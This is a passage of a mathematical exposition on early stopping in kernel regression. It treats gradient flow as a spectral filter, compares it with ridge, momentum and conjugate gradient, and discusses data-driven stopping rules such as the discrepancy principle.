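| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.000016 |

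A better-aligned target needs fewer directions, so training can stop sooner and fit less noise. Faster eigenvalue decay also reduces the error, but it requires longer training because the eigenvalues are much smaller. With s = 1 and α = 4, training on a sample of 1,000 should stop at t = 251 instead of 100, even though only about 4 directions have entered the fit by then.

Restoring the noise variance σ² to the formula replaces n with n/σ², so training should stop earlier when labels are noisier. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for random features with power-law kernel eigenvalues.

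### What the theorems guarantee

The balance above assumes the population's eigenfunctions are known. A proof has to use the sample's eigenvectors instead, and the early proofs gave slower rates.

The 2007 theorem of Yao and colleagues uses the source condition but not eigenvalue decay. It shows that gradient descent with a constant step size, stopped after about n^(1/(2r + 2)) steps, has a squared error of order n^(−r/(r + 1)). For r = ½ and 1,000 examples, this rate is 0.1, compared with 0.01 in the table for s = 1. Ignoring eigenvalue decay accounts for part of the gap, since the best rate that doesn't use it, n^(−2r/(2r + 1)), is 0.032. The remaining difference, between 0.032 and 0.1, comes from the method of proof.

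*On regularization algorithms in learning theory* (Bauer, Pereverzev and Rosasco, 2007) showed that a general class of regularisation methods from inverse problems, including gradient descent, learns consistently and at a fast rate. Because the sample and population eigenvectors differ, a proof can't compare the two operators one direction at a time. Yao and colleagues explain that Bauer and his co-authors instead used operator monotonicity, which means that certain functions preserve the ordering of two operators. They reached the best rate that doesn't depend on eigenvalue decay, if f* lies in the kernel's function space. Yao and colleagues described the question as open for less regular targets, with r below ½.

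Raskutti and colleagues included eigenvalue decay. They assumed that f* has bounded norm in the kernel's function space, which corresponds to s = 1, and that the eigenvalues are at most a constant times i^(−α). Their stopping rule, which they compute from the data, then has an expected squared error of at most a constant times

(σ²/n)^(α/(α + 1)).

This rate is minimax-optimal, meaning no method can guarantee a better exponent for every f* in the class. They also proved that running too long hurts prediction. If the eigenvalues decay no faster than i^(−α), the expected error at any time t is at least a quarter of σ²t^(1/α)/n, until that quantity reaches 1.

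A simulation tested the predicted rate on the V-shaped function, using a kernel with α = 2, for which the error should fall as n^(−2/3). The sample size n ranged from 10 to 300, with 10,000 draws of the noise at each size. The average error raised to the power −3/2 increased linearly with n, as the theory predicts.

*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to every degree of alignment. It shows that gradient descent reaches the rate n^(−sα/(sα + 1)) for all α > 1 and s ≥ 0 in linear regression whose features have independent, light-tailed coordinates after rescaling. It also shows that no method can improve on this rate across the whole class, so the rates in the table are the best possible under these assumptions.

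They also construct an example in which alignment is perfect but gradient descent does badly at every stopping time. The target lies entirely along the leading eigendirection, whose eigenvalue is n^(−0.9). The other directions, about n² or more, share one tiny eigenvalue. Their variances add up to about 1, so a sample of n points has a cluster of sample eigenvalues near 1/n. When n = 10,000, the leading eigenvalue is only 2.5 times as large as those in the cluster.

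In this example the error is at least of order n^(−0.2) at every stopping time, even with noiseless labels. Halving that lower bound takes 32 times as much data. So even when the target lies in the leading direction, the eigenvalues must fall fast enough for the sample to separate that direction from the rest.

### Corrections when the sample mixes directions

Cheng calculates the error of gradient flow when the sample distorts the spectrum in this way. Each population eigendirection is spread over many sample eigendirections with different eigenvalues, so the fraction of its signal still missing at time t is an average of exp(−λt) over those eigenvalues, instead of the single exponential in the simple formula. The mixing also adds a second term to the squared bias, even if the labels contain no noise. The optimal stopping time, if one exists, is still where the variance rises as fast as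 the squared bias falls.

Cheng's experiments used between 64 and 512 examples and targets whose weights peaked around the 16th or 24th eigendirection, so the signal was not in the first few directions. The formulas closely matched the average error over 400 simulated samples. The benefit of early stopping depended jointly on the eigenvalues, the sample size and the target. For eigenvalues proportional to i^(−1.05), no finite stopping time beat training to convergence at these sample sizes.

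### A signal that is visible only for a time

Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, ask when a signal can be detected in the trained weights. In their model, gradient flow trains a square weight matrix A on noisy examples of a map that acts along a single direction. They compute the eigenvalues of A + Aᵀ at each training time. Noise alone produces a continuous band of eigenvalues, and the signal is detectable when one eigenvalue lies outside that band. That eigenvalue's eigenvector then overlaps with the true direction.

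In the main example, half of the input directions have a covariance eigenvalue of 1 (the fast half) and the other half have 0.01 (the slow half). Training multiplies the label noise in the fast half by 1 − exp(−t), which never exceeds 1. In the slow half, the multiplier is (1 − exp(−0.01t))/0.1, which is 0.95 at t = 10 and 6.3 at t = 100, and approaches 10 as training continues. The signal therefore appears early in the fast half, and noise in the slow half later widens the band until it can cover the signal's eigenvalue.

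A weak signal never leaves the band, while a strong one leaves and stays outside. A signal of intermediate strength leaves at some time t₁ and returns at a later time t₂, so only a run that stops between these times can recover its direction. In the calculations, the overlap with the true direction peaked strictly between t₁ and t₂.

Coeurdoux and colleagues state the three cases as a conjecture because they have not ruled out other patterns. They do prove that, in the limit of equal eigenvalues, the strength needed for detection falls steadily over time. In that limit, a signal stays visible once it emerges, so the temporary window depends on unequal eigenvalues.

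A signal can appear and then disappear during training even when the eigenvalues don't form two groups. In simulations with a continuous power-law spectrum, signals of strength 2 and 3 were visible only for a time, a signal of strength 10 stayed visible, and signals of strength 1 or less never appeared. Signals also appeared and then disappeared in both layers of a small nonlinear network.

Two things limit the comparison with the earlier formulas. First, training starts from random weights instead of zero, so when the window opens also depends on how fast the initial randomness decays. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, some of that randomness never decays. The weakest detectable strength is 1.69 when there are as many examples as dimensions, and about 41 when there are a hundred times fewer examples than dimensions. Second, the window concerns detection, and Coeurdoux and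 colleagues have not worked out how the overlap relates to test error.

### A target in the trailing directions

Early stopping can increase the error when the signal lies in directions with small eigenvalues, which the filter suppresses. The previous example shows this if the true coefficients are changed to 0, 0 and 3 while the eigenvalues (1, 0.1 and 0.01), noise and sample size stay the same. Stopping at t = 18 was best for the previous coefficients and cut the error to an eighth, but it now leaves 84 per cent of the only nonzero component out of the fit. The estimation risk is 6.39, almost six times the 1.11 at convergence.

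The best stopping time for the new target is about 230, which gives a risk of 1.01, only 9 per cent below the risk at convergence. By then, the fit has included the full noise from the two leading directions for most of the run. No choice of t can avoid this, because a fit that includes most of the trailing component must include an even larger fraction of the leading ones.

The learning rates show the same problem in a milder form. With α = 2 and an alignment of only s = 0.1, the error falls as n^(−1/6), from 0.32 at n = 1,000 examples to 0.10 at a million. The best training time for 1,000 examples is about 100,000, which is 1,000 times the best time for s = 1.

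The labels, unlike the eigenvalues, give some evidence of whether the target is aligned with the leading eigendirections. The expected square of their component along an eigendirection is nλθ² + σ², where σ² is the noise variance, so squared trailing components that are consistently larger than σ² suggest signal there. In that case, changing the kernel can help more than changing the stopping time. On the four-point path, for example, training with the graph Laplacian as the kernel would fit the zigzag first.

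## How ridge, step size and the choice of optimiser change the filter

Other fitting methods use the same eigendirections as gradient flow but give them different filter factors. Some change only how sharply the filter separates leading from trailing directions, while others change the order in which the directions enter the fit.

### Ridge regression and spectral cut-off

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients and solves the penalised problem exactly. It minimises

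(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + ρ‖β‖²,

and along an eigendirection with eigenvalue λ the solution contains the fraction

λ/(λ + ρ)

of the labels' component. The factor equals one half at λ = ρ, so ρ marks the boundary of the filter, as 1/t does for gradient flow. Statisticians know spectral cut-off, the sharp filter described earlier, as principal component regression. With all three boundaries at 0.1, the earlier example gives these factors.

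| Eigenvalue λ | Gradient flow, t = 10 | Ridge, ρ = 0.1 | Cut-off, keeping λ ≥ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0 |

Ridge and gradient flow fit the trailing direction almost equally, because both filter factors are close to λt when λt is small. They differ most in the leading direction. Gradient flow leaves a fraction exp(−λt) of each component unfitted, while ridge with ρ = 1/t leaves 1/(1 + λt), which shrinks far more slowly as λt grows. For λ = 1 and t = 10, these fractions are 0.005 per cent and 9.1 per cent.

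Ridge fits 99 per cent of the leading component only if ρ falls to about 0.01, and it then also fits half of the trailing component. Gradient flow fits 99 per cent of the leading component at t = 4.6, when it has fitted less than 5 per cent of the trailing component.

Ridge and gradient descent also differ in how much computation they need. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, count the operations for n examples and p features. Solving ridge directly takes on the order of np · min(n, p) operations, and each step of gradient descent takes on the order of np. Gradient descent therefore needs less computation if it stops in fewer than min(n, p) steps. A single run also produces a fit for every stopping time up to that point, whereas ridge needs a new solution for each penalty.

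### The 1.69 bound

Ali and colleagues proved that the risk of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge with ρ = 1/t. The proof compares the two methods one direction at a time. With x = λt, the squared bias of gradient flow is θ² exp(−2x), which never exceeds ridge's θ²/(1 + x)², because exp(x) is at least 1 + x. The variance is proportional to the squared filter factor. Gradient flow's factor is at most 1.2985 times ridge's, with the largest ratio near x = 1.8, and squaring 1.2985 gives 1.69. The bound of 1.69 therefore holds for the error in each direction, and so for the total risk.

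The bound holds for any features, any true coefficients and every stopping time, if the labels follow a linear model whose noise is uncorrelated and has constant variance. It covers errors in the coefficients and in predictions at the training inputs. For predictions at new inputs, Ali and colleagues had to average over true coefficients drawn from a spherical prior, a distribution that favours no direction. Without the average, errors in different sample eigendirections can interact, so the comparison can't be made one direction at a time.

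In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the risk of gradient flow at time t was never more than 22 per cent above that of the ridge fit with ρ = 1/t. The lowest risks of the two methods differed by 0.4 per cent. When the fits were matched by the size of their coefficients instead, the largest gap along the path fell to 0.5 per cent. Ali and colleagues had no theory to explain why this match was so close.

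A similar argument shows that, for fixed inputs, the risk of spectral cut-off is at most four times that of ridge, a result Wu and colleagues credit to Dhillon and colleagues (2013). If the cut-off threshold equals ρ, ridge fits at least half of every component that the cut-off keeps, so its variance there is at least a quarter of the cut-off's. Ridge also misses at least half of every component that the cut-off drops, so its squared bias there is at least a quarter of the cut-off's.

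### Which method wins when both are well tuned

In practice, people choose the penalty or the stopping time to suit the problem, so the comparison that matters is between the best version of each. The best filter factor along a single direction, nλθ²/(nλθ² + σ²), can also be written as

λ/(λ + σ²/(nθ²)).

If θ² is the same in every direction, the optimal filter is exactly the ridge filter with ρ = σ²/(nθ²), and one penalty is optimal for all directions. No stopping time can achieve this, because the curve 1 − exp(−λt) meets any ridge curve at no more than one positive eigenvalue.

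A spherical prior makes θ² equal across directions on average. Ali and colleagues proved that, under this prior, the Bayes risk (the risk averaged over the prior) of best-tuned gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of best-tuned ridge. *Accelerated Gradient Flow* (2022) lowers the upper limit to 1.0786 for errors in the coefficients. The improvement comes from stopping sooner than t = 1/ρ. At that time, gradient flow fits more of every component than ridge does, and stopping at about 0.46/ρ instead removes most of the excess noise.

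Stark and Steinberger showed that, under the same prior, unpenalised gradient descent can match the error of the best ridge fit only in degenerate cases, such as when all the non-zero sample eigenvalues are equal. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová studied a classification task with partly random labels, where the true rule also favours no direction. Whenever stopping before interpolation helped in their model, the best ridge penalty gave a strictly lower test error, though the differences were small.

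The ranking can reverse when the target favours some directions. Stark and Steinberger note that their result fails if the true coefficients lie along the leading eigenvector. The table below gives the lowest estimation risk each method can reach with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, 100 examples and σ² = 1.

| True coefficients | Gradient flow | Ridge | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.010 |
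| 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.120 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.610 | 0.601 | 1.110 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 1.010 | 1.008 | 1.110 |

Gradient flow has less than half the risk of ridge when the whole target lies in the leading direction. When the coefficients are equal, ridge has the lower risk, by less than 2 per cent. The cut-off does best in the first two rows, where a threshold separates nearly all of the signal from the noisiest directions, and worst in the last two, where no such threshold exists.

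Wu and colleagues proved that this lopsided pattern is general. For every ridge penalty, some stopping time gives an expected error on new inputs within a constant factor of ridge's. Their theorem requires features that are independent and light-tailed after rescaling, and a bounded signal-to-noise ratio. It also averages over the signs of the target's components, which they describe as a technical convenience. The constant can exceed 1.69, but the theorem covers non-spherical targets, which Ali and colleagues had left open for new inputs.

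On some problems the error of ridge exceeds that of early stopping by a factor that grows as a power of n, whatever the penalty, so no constant bounds the ratio. Early stopping is therefore the safer choice when the target may be smooth, since its estimation risk is at most about 8 per cent higher than that of ridge if the target turns out to be spherical.

### Saturation

Ridge falls behind by a power of n because it keeps shrinking the leading components. Recall that the alignment s measures how fast the target's components fall relative to the eigenvalues. The squared bias of ridge depends on the largest value of

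λˢ · ρ²/(λ + ρ)².

For s up to 2, this is of order ρˢ, so a smoother target reduces the bias. For s above 2, the leading directions dominate and the expression is of order ρ², however small the trailing components are. Ridge therefore doesn't benefit from smoothness beyond s = 2, a limit called saturation.

Lo Gerfo and colleagues describe the limit with a filter's qualification, the largest ν for which λ^ν times the unfitted fraction stays below a constant times ρ^ν at every eigenvalue. Ridge has a qualification of 1, which corresponds to s = 2 because the bias is squared. Gradient flow has infinite qualification because, with 1/t in place of ρ, its exponential decay satisfies the condition for every ν.

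Gradient descent attains the best possible rate, n^(−sα/(sα + 1)), for every s. Wu and colleagues show that for each s above 2 there is a problem on which ridge's error is at least of order n^(−2α/(2α + 1)) for every penalty. With α = 2 and s = 4, the exponents are −0.89 for gradient descent and −0.80 for ridge. Ignoring constants, the errors with a million examples are then 0.000005 and 0.000016.

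Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto noticed this difference in 2007, but could compare only the upper bounds known at the time. In *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) place ridge's saturation point at the same smoothness of 2 when the input dimension is fixed.

### Combining a penalty with early stopping

Gradient flow can also run on the ridge objective itself. Starting from zero, its filter factor is

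[λ/(λ + ρ)] · [1 − exp(−(λ + ρ)t)].

This factor is close to the factor for an ordinary ridge fit with penalty ρ + 1/t. The ratio between them is the same function as before, with x = (λ + ρ)t, so it never exceeds 1.2985. *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression* (2025) proves a corresponding bound on the prediction risk. Stopping at time t therefore acts roughly like adding 1/t to the penalty.

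If the penalty is large enough, stopping early only does harm. Stark and Steinberger proved this for a spherical target and a penalty ρ at or above the optimal value. If the step size is at most 1/(λ₁ + ρ), where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, the expected error on new inputs then falls at every step instead of following the usual U-shaped curve. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* also reports a penalty threshold above which early stopping no longer helps. In its simulations with weaker penalties, early stopping brought the risk down close to that of the best ridge fit.

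### Steps too large for the leading direction

The results so far assume that ηλ is at most 1, which makes the leading direction the fastest. Gradient descent still converges for any ηλ below 2, but when ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step multiplies the unfitted part of a component by a negative factor, 1 − ηλ. The component then overshoots its target at every step, alternating above and below it.

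Suppose η = 1.9. For the leading direction, with λ = 1, the multiplier is −0.9, so the error changes sign and shrinks by a tenth at each step. For a middle direction with λ = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.81, and the error converges twice as fast. After ten steps the fit contains 88 per cent of the middle component and 65 per cent of the leading one. After eleven steps it contains 90 per cent of the middle component and 131 per cent of the leading one.

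The next table gives the number of steps until each component stays within 1 per cent of its final value.

| Eigenvalue λ | η = 1 | η = 1.9 | η = 1.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 44 | 228 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 22 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 241 | 231 |

With η = 1.98, early stopping fully fits only the middle direction and leaves the leading and trailing directions partly fitted. Yet this step size is almost optimal for convergence. Stark and Steinberger show that the slowest component converges fastest when η is 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which is 1.9802 here. At that value, the leading and trailing directions converge equally slowly.

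Beugnot and Mairal (2022), in *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods*, show that the learning rate also changes the make-up of early-stopped solutions in realistic kernel problems. They find that large rates can help when the training and test objectives differ. In a simple example with two eigendirections, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, the labels are noiseless and both initial coefficient errors are 1. Training stops when the loss, the sum of λ times the squared errors, has fallen to 0.001. With small steps, almost all the remaining error is in the second direction, and the squared coefficient error is 0.01. With η = 1.9, almost all of it is in the first direction, and the squared coefficient error is 0.001. The two fits have the same training loss, but the second has a tenth of the test error if the test objective weights both coefficients equally. Beugnot and Mairal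 also explain why large rates can help in classification even without a mismatch between the training and test data.

Starting with larger steps and then reducing them has a related effect. *The Directional Bias Helps Stochastic Gradient Descent to Generalize in Kernel Regression* (2022) studies stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small part of the data. A long first stage with moderate steps, followed by a second stage with smaller ones, biases the method towards the direction with the largest eigenvalue, which improves the bound on its test error. The paper offers this as an explanation for the common practice of keeping the learning rate high until the error levels off and then lowering it.

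Wu and colleagues cover only the usual range of step sizes. They conjecture that larger steps, which make the iterates oscillate, would let gradient descent perform as well as ridge even when ridge uses a negative penalty, which is optimal in some problems. A negative penalty ρ resembles an overshooting step because its filter factor λ/(λ + ρ) exceeds 1 when λ > −ρ.

### One pass through the data

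Wu and colleagues also compare gradient descent with stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. A single pass has n steps of limited size, so its total training time is at most of order n, which is too short for poorly aligned targets. In the earlier case with α = 2 and s = 0.1, the best training time for gradient descent grows as n^(5/3). The best guarantee for one pass is an error of about n^(−0.1). For a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.25, compared with 0.10 for gradient descent. One pass has this disadvantage whenever s is below 1 − 1/α.

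A single stochastic pass can also have a much lower error than full gradient descent. In the earlier example with one leading eigenvalue and a great many tiny ones, the stochastic pass reaches an error of order (log n)/n, while gradient descent's error is at least of order n^(−0.2). Gradient descent uses the same n points at every step, so it can't avoid the distortion that the tiny directions cause in that sample. The stochastic method uses a fresh example at each step, so its average progress follows the population's eigenvalues.

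This reversal depends on the many tiny eigenvalues having a large combined weight. If the eigenvalues fall quickly without such a cluster, as under an exact power law, well-stopped gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than one pass.

### Momentum

Momentum methods carry part of each step over into the next, so repeated steps in the same direction gather speed. In the limit of small steps, Nesterov's version of the method follows

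a″ + (3/τ)a′ = λ(b − a),

where a is the fitted component, b is the labels' component and the clock is τ = k√η. Gradient flow starts with a constant velocity, so a component initially grows in proportion to λt. With momentum it starts with a constant acceleration and grows in proportion to λτ². The boundary of the filter therefore falls as 1/k² instead of 1/k, and a trailing direction enters after roughly the square root of the number of steps.

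Solving the equation from rest gives the filter factor

1 − 2J₁(z)/z, with z = τ√λ,

where J₁ is a Bessel function, a wave that slowly dies away. With η = 1 and λ = 0.01, the factor reaches 0.632 after about 26 steps, compared with 100 for gradient descent. For λ = 0.0001 it takes about 260 steps instead of 10,000.

With momentum, the filter factor rises to 1.13 and then oscillates around 1 with shrinking swings, so some leading components overshoot while trailing ones are still being fitted. Momentum mainly saves computing time, because it fits much the same directions in fewer steps. It also makes the result more sensitive to when training stops. Running for 10 per cent more steps lowers the boundary by 17 per cent with momentum, compared with 9 per cent with gradient descent.

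### Conjugate gradient

After k steps of gradient descent, the unfitted fraction of each component is (1 − ηλ)ᵏ, a polynomial in λ that equals 1 at λ = 0. Among all such polynomials of degree at most k, the least-squares form of conjugate gradient, a classical method for solving linear equations, uses the one that minimises the training error for the given labels. Its filter therefore depends on the labels as well as the eigenvalues.

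With the same eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and labels that have a component of 1 along every direction, the filter factors after two steps are 0.999, 1.097 and 0.120. If the middle component is 0.1 instead, the factors become 1.000, 5.43 and 0.597. The trailing factor rises fivefold, although the eigenvalue and the label component in that direction are unchanged. Because there is less to fit in the middle direction, the second step mainly fits the trailing one.

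After three steps of conjugate gradient, the polynomial can be zero at all three eigenvalues, so the method interpolates the labels exactly. Gradient flow takes until t = 460 to fit 99 per cent of the trailing component. Conjugate gradient therefore has very few stopping points when there are few distinct eigenvalues.

The dependence on the labels also complicates the theory, because the earlier split into squared bias and variance treats the filter factors as fixed numbers, while here the noise in the labels changes them. *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression* instead bases its analysis on orthogonality properties of the polynomial that gives the unfitted fractions.

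### Preconditioning

Preconditioning multiplies each correction by a matrix P, usually to speed up the slow directions. If P has the same eigenvectors as K/n, the filter keeps its form, but each direction's speed λ is multiplied by the corresponding eigenvalue of P. For example, if P is the inverse square root of K/n, speeds of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 become 1, 0.32 and 0.1.

Preconditioning with the full inverse of K/n gives every direction the same speed. The filter factor after k steps is then 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ for every non-zero eigenvalue, so the fitted values are the interpolating fit multiplied by this factor. The stopping time still controls the size of the fit but no longer selects among directions. For the four targets in the table of best risks, the lowest risks under this method are 0.53, 0.72, 0.81 and 0.99. The first three are well above those of gradient flow. The fourth, for the target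 in the trailing direction, is slightly lower than under any of the other methods, because this method no longer fits the noise in the leading directions first.

A milder choice, P = (K/n + ρI)⁻¹, connects preconditioning to ridge. The speeds become λ/(λ + ρ), so one full step from zero gives the ridge fit exactly. After k full steps, the unfitted fraction is

[ρ/(λ + ρ)]ᵏ.

This is iterated Tikhonov regularisation, another of the methods that Lo Gerfo and colleagues treat as spectral filters. Each step raises the qualification by 1, so after k steps saturation begins at s = 2k instead of s = 2. Two steps are enough to exploit a target with s = 4, where a single ridge fit has already saturated.

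## Choosing the stopping time from data

The best stopping time depends on the true coefficients and the noise variance σ², which are unknown in practice. Stopping rules replace them with quantities computed from the data, and some rules require more prior knowledge than others.

| Rule | Needed besides the data and kernel | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-out validation | Nothing, but some examples are lost to training | Error on the held-out examples starts to rise |
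| Eigenvalue complexity | σ² and a bound on the norm of f* | Estimated variance overtakes a bound on the bias |
| Discrepancy principle | σ² | Mean squared residual falls to σ² |
| Smoothed discrepancy principle | σ² and a choice of weights | Weighted residual falls to the level expected from noise |
| Cross-validation formulas | Nothing | Estimated prediction error is lowest |
| Likelihood | Nothing | Remaining losses are uncorrelated with the eigenvalues |

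### Hold-out validation

Hold-out validation trains on part of the data and measures the error on the rest. The noise in the held-out labels is independent of the fit, so the expected squared error on them is the squared distance from f* plus σ². This constant doesn't change which stopping time minimizes the expected error, so the rule doesn't require an estimate of σ².

Raskutti and colleagues tested a version in which gradient descent trains on half of the examples and stops just before the error on the other half first increases. If the error falls as n^(−2/3), training on half the sample raises it by 59 per cent. Retraining on all the data brings back the held-out examples, but the best stopping time for the full sample is somewhat longer than the one found on half of it.

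Raskutti and colleagues cite an analysis by Caponnetto in which hold-out reaches the optimal rate for functions with at most one derivative, but not in general. Cross-validation repeats the split several times so that every example is used for both training and validation. With only five or ten splits, it can be badly biased when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples, as Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) note in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*.

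### A rule based on the kernel's eigenvalues

Raskutti and colleagues proposed a rule that uses all the data for training. In the notation used here, it stops at the last step before

(σ²/n) · Σᵢ min{1, λᵢt} > 1/(4e²t).

The sum on the left is within a factor of two of the effective degrees of freedom, so the left side approximates the variance and rises with time. The right side is proportional to an upper bound on the squared bias that holds if f* has norm at most 1 in the kernel's function space. The right side falls with time, so the two sides cross once.

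In the earlier simulation with the shallow V, 100 points and σ² = 1, the kernel that produces piecewise straight curves has a largest eigenvalue of 0.409, and its other eigenvalues add up to 0.096. At t = 2.5 the rule's sum is 1.24, below the threshold of 100/(4e²t) = 1.35. One step later, at t = 2.75, the sum is 1.26, which exceeds the new threshold of 1.23. The rule therefore stops after ten steps of 0.25, whereas the error in the simulation reached its minimum by about the twentieth step.

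With high probability, the squared error at every step up to the stopping time is at most 4/(et). At the stopping time, the error has the minimax-optimal order given earlier, or order σ²m/n if the kernel has only m non-zero eigenvalues.

This rule uses the labels only to estimate σ². It therefore stops at the same time for a very smooth target as for a barely admissible one, and can't benefit from the extra smoothness.

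Raskutti and colleagues compared their eigenvalue rule with hold-out and with Stein's unbiased risk estimate. Stein's estimate is the mean squared residual plus 2σ²/n times the effective degrees of freedom, minus σ², and training stops when it first rises. They knew of no guarantee for early stopping with this estimate. The comparison used the shallow V again, with an estimated σ² and the same sample sizes as their test of the error rate. The eigenvalue rule had a lower average error than both alternatives once the sample exceeded 50 points.

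### The discrepancy principle

A stopping rule based on the residuals can adapt to the target f*. If the fit equalled f*, the residuals would be just the noise, with a mean square of about σ². The discrepancy principle, which comes from inverse problems, stops training as soon as the mean squared residual falls to σ².

To see why this is a sensible time to stop, write gᵢ for the filter factors. The expected mean squared residual minus σ² equals

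squared bias − (σ²/n) · Σᵢ gᵢ(2 − gᵢ).

It reaches zero when the squared bias equals the second term, which is between one and two times the product of σ²/n and the effective degrees of freedom. So on average the rule stops near the point where bias and variance balance.

For example, on the four-point path, let f* have components 4, 2, 0 and 0 along the constant, slope, valley and zigzag eigenvectors, each scaled to length 1. Let σ² = 1, and suppose the noise adds 1 to each component, so the labels have components 5, 3, 1 and 1. Each step of size 1 multiplies the four residual components by 0.50, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.93. The second case below changes the noise along the zigzag from 1 to 2.

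| Step | Mean squared residual | Mean squared error from f* | Residual, noisier zigzag | Error, noisier zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 5.00 | 9.75 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 0.71 | 3.30 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 1.45 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

In the first case, the residual drops below 1 at step 2, where the error is also smallest. In the second case, step 2 is still best, but the rule doesn't stop training until step 3, where the error is two and a half times as large. The extra noise lies in the direction that training fits most slowly, so it keeps the residual high. Training then lowers the residual mainly by fitting more of the other components, including their noise.

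### Why smooth targets defeat the plain rule

The same thing happens in large samples. The mean of the squared noise over n samples equals σ² only on average. For normal noise, its standard deviation is σ²√(2/n), or 0.045σ² when n = 1,000. Completely fitting one direction reduces the noise in the mean squared residual by only σ²/n on average, or 0.001σ². If the target is smooth and the best fit uses about ten directions, the rule has to detect a change of about 0.01σ² in a quantity that fluctuates by 0.045σ². If the noise happens to be one standard deviation above its mean, the run must fit roughly 45 more directions of noise before it stops.

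*Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms* (Celisse and Wahl, 2020) proves that, with high probability, the error at the stopping time is at most a constant times the lowest expected error on the path, plus a term of order σ²/√n. It also cites earlier work showing that, for spectral cut-off, stopping rules based on the residuals can't avoid such a term.

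The extra term is harmless if the best achievable error shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2). In the earlier notation, this means sα < 1, where s is the alignment of the target and α the decay rate of the eigenvalues. The best fit then uses more than about √n directions, enough to stand out from the fluctuations. But if the target is in the kernel's function space, the extra term always dominates, because s is at least 1 and α is above 1. With α = 2, s = 1 and a million examples, the extra term is 0.001 and the best achievable error is about 0.0001, ignoring constants.

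### Smoothing the residuals

Most of the fluctuation comes from the many trailing directions, which contain almost no signal if the target is smooth. Celisse and Wahl therefore weight each squared residual component by λ/(λ + 1/T), where T is the latest allowed stopping time. Training stops when the weighted sum, divided by n, falls to the value expected from noise alone, or at T if that comes first. The extra error term then depends on the number of directions that a run of length T would use, instead of on all n.

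Averyanov and Celisse (2020), in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, use the weight λᵖ. They proved that the rule reaches the minimax-optimal rate at the training inputs for any f* in the kernel's function space, provided that the eigenvalues decay as i^(−α) and

1/(α + 1) ≤ p < 1/α.

For α = 2, the exponent p can take any value in the range 1/3 ≤ p < 1/2. If only m eigenvalues are non-zero, no weighting is needed, because the rule can ignore the directions with eigenvalue zero.

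For example, suppose λᵢ = i^(−2), n = 1,000 and p = 1/3. In units of σ²/n, the total weighted noise in the first ten directions has a mean of 4.1, and the total over all 1,000 directions has a standard deviation of 2.6. Without weights, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 44.7.

Celisse and Wahl's rule also adapts to smoother targets. They choose T, the latest stopping time, from the kernel eigenvalues by a criterion they identify with Raskutti and colleagues' stopping rule. The residuals then determine whether to stop sooner. With this T, the error has the optimal order for every s from 1 to 2 + 1/α. For α = 2 and s = 2, the guaranteed rate improves from n^(−2/3) to n^(−4/5).

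Smoothing has a drawback when the target is rough, because the weights also suppress any signal in the trailing directions. Celisse and Wahl tested both versions on 200 to 1,000 evenly spaced points, with σ² = 1 known and 200 repetitions. On a target with several jumps, the plain rule's error was closer to that of the best possible stopping time than the smoothed rule's was, at every sample size. On a smooth wave, the plain rule had the highest error with both kernels they tried, and its stopping times varied much more across repetitions.

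Averyanov and Celisse compared their smoothed rule with others on 40 to 400 points, with a noise standard deviation of 0.15 and 100 repetitions. On the shallow V, hold-out and the eigenvalue rule performed slightly better than the smoothed rule, but the difference had almost vanished by 400 points. Hold-out did relatively better here than in Raskutti and colleagues' comparison on the same function, where the noise standard deviation was 1.

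On a second target, 0.9x² sin(8πx), hold-out did best and the smoothed rule came close, but the eigenvalue rule failed completely. The eigenvalue rule assumes that the target's squared norm in the kernel's function space is at most 1, but here it is about 51. The rule's bound on the bias is therefore far too small, so it stops much too early.

### When the noise variance is unknown

In practice, every rule that uses σ² needs an estimate of it, but some rules are more sensitive to a wrong estimate than others. In the first four-point case, where σ² is 1, the plain discrepancy principle stops at step 1 if σ² is set to 3, and the error there is ten times the error at step 2. If σ² is set to 0.25, it stops at step 4, where the error is five times the error at step 2.

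The estimate of σ² must be more accurate when the sample is larger. With 1,000 examples, a 10 per cent underestimate lowers the threshold by 0.1σ², equal to the noise in about 100 fully fitted directions. A 10 per cent overestimate stops the run while the squared bias is still about 0.1σ². For the eigenvalue rule with α = 2, the stopping time is proportional to (n/σ²)^(2/3), so the same overestimate shortens training by only 6 per cent.

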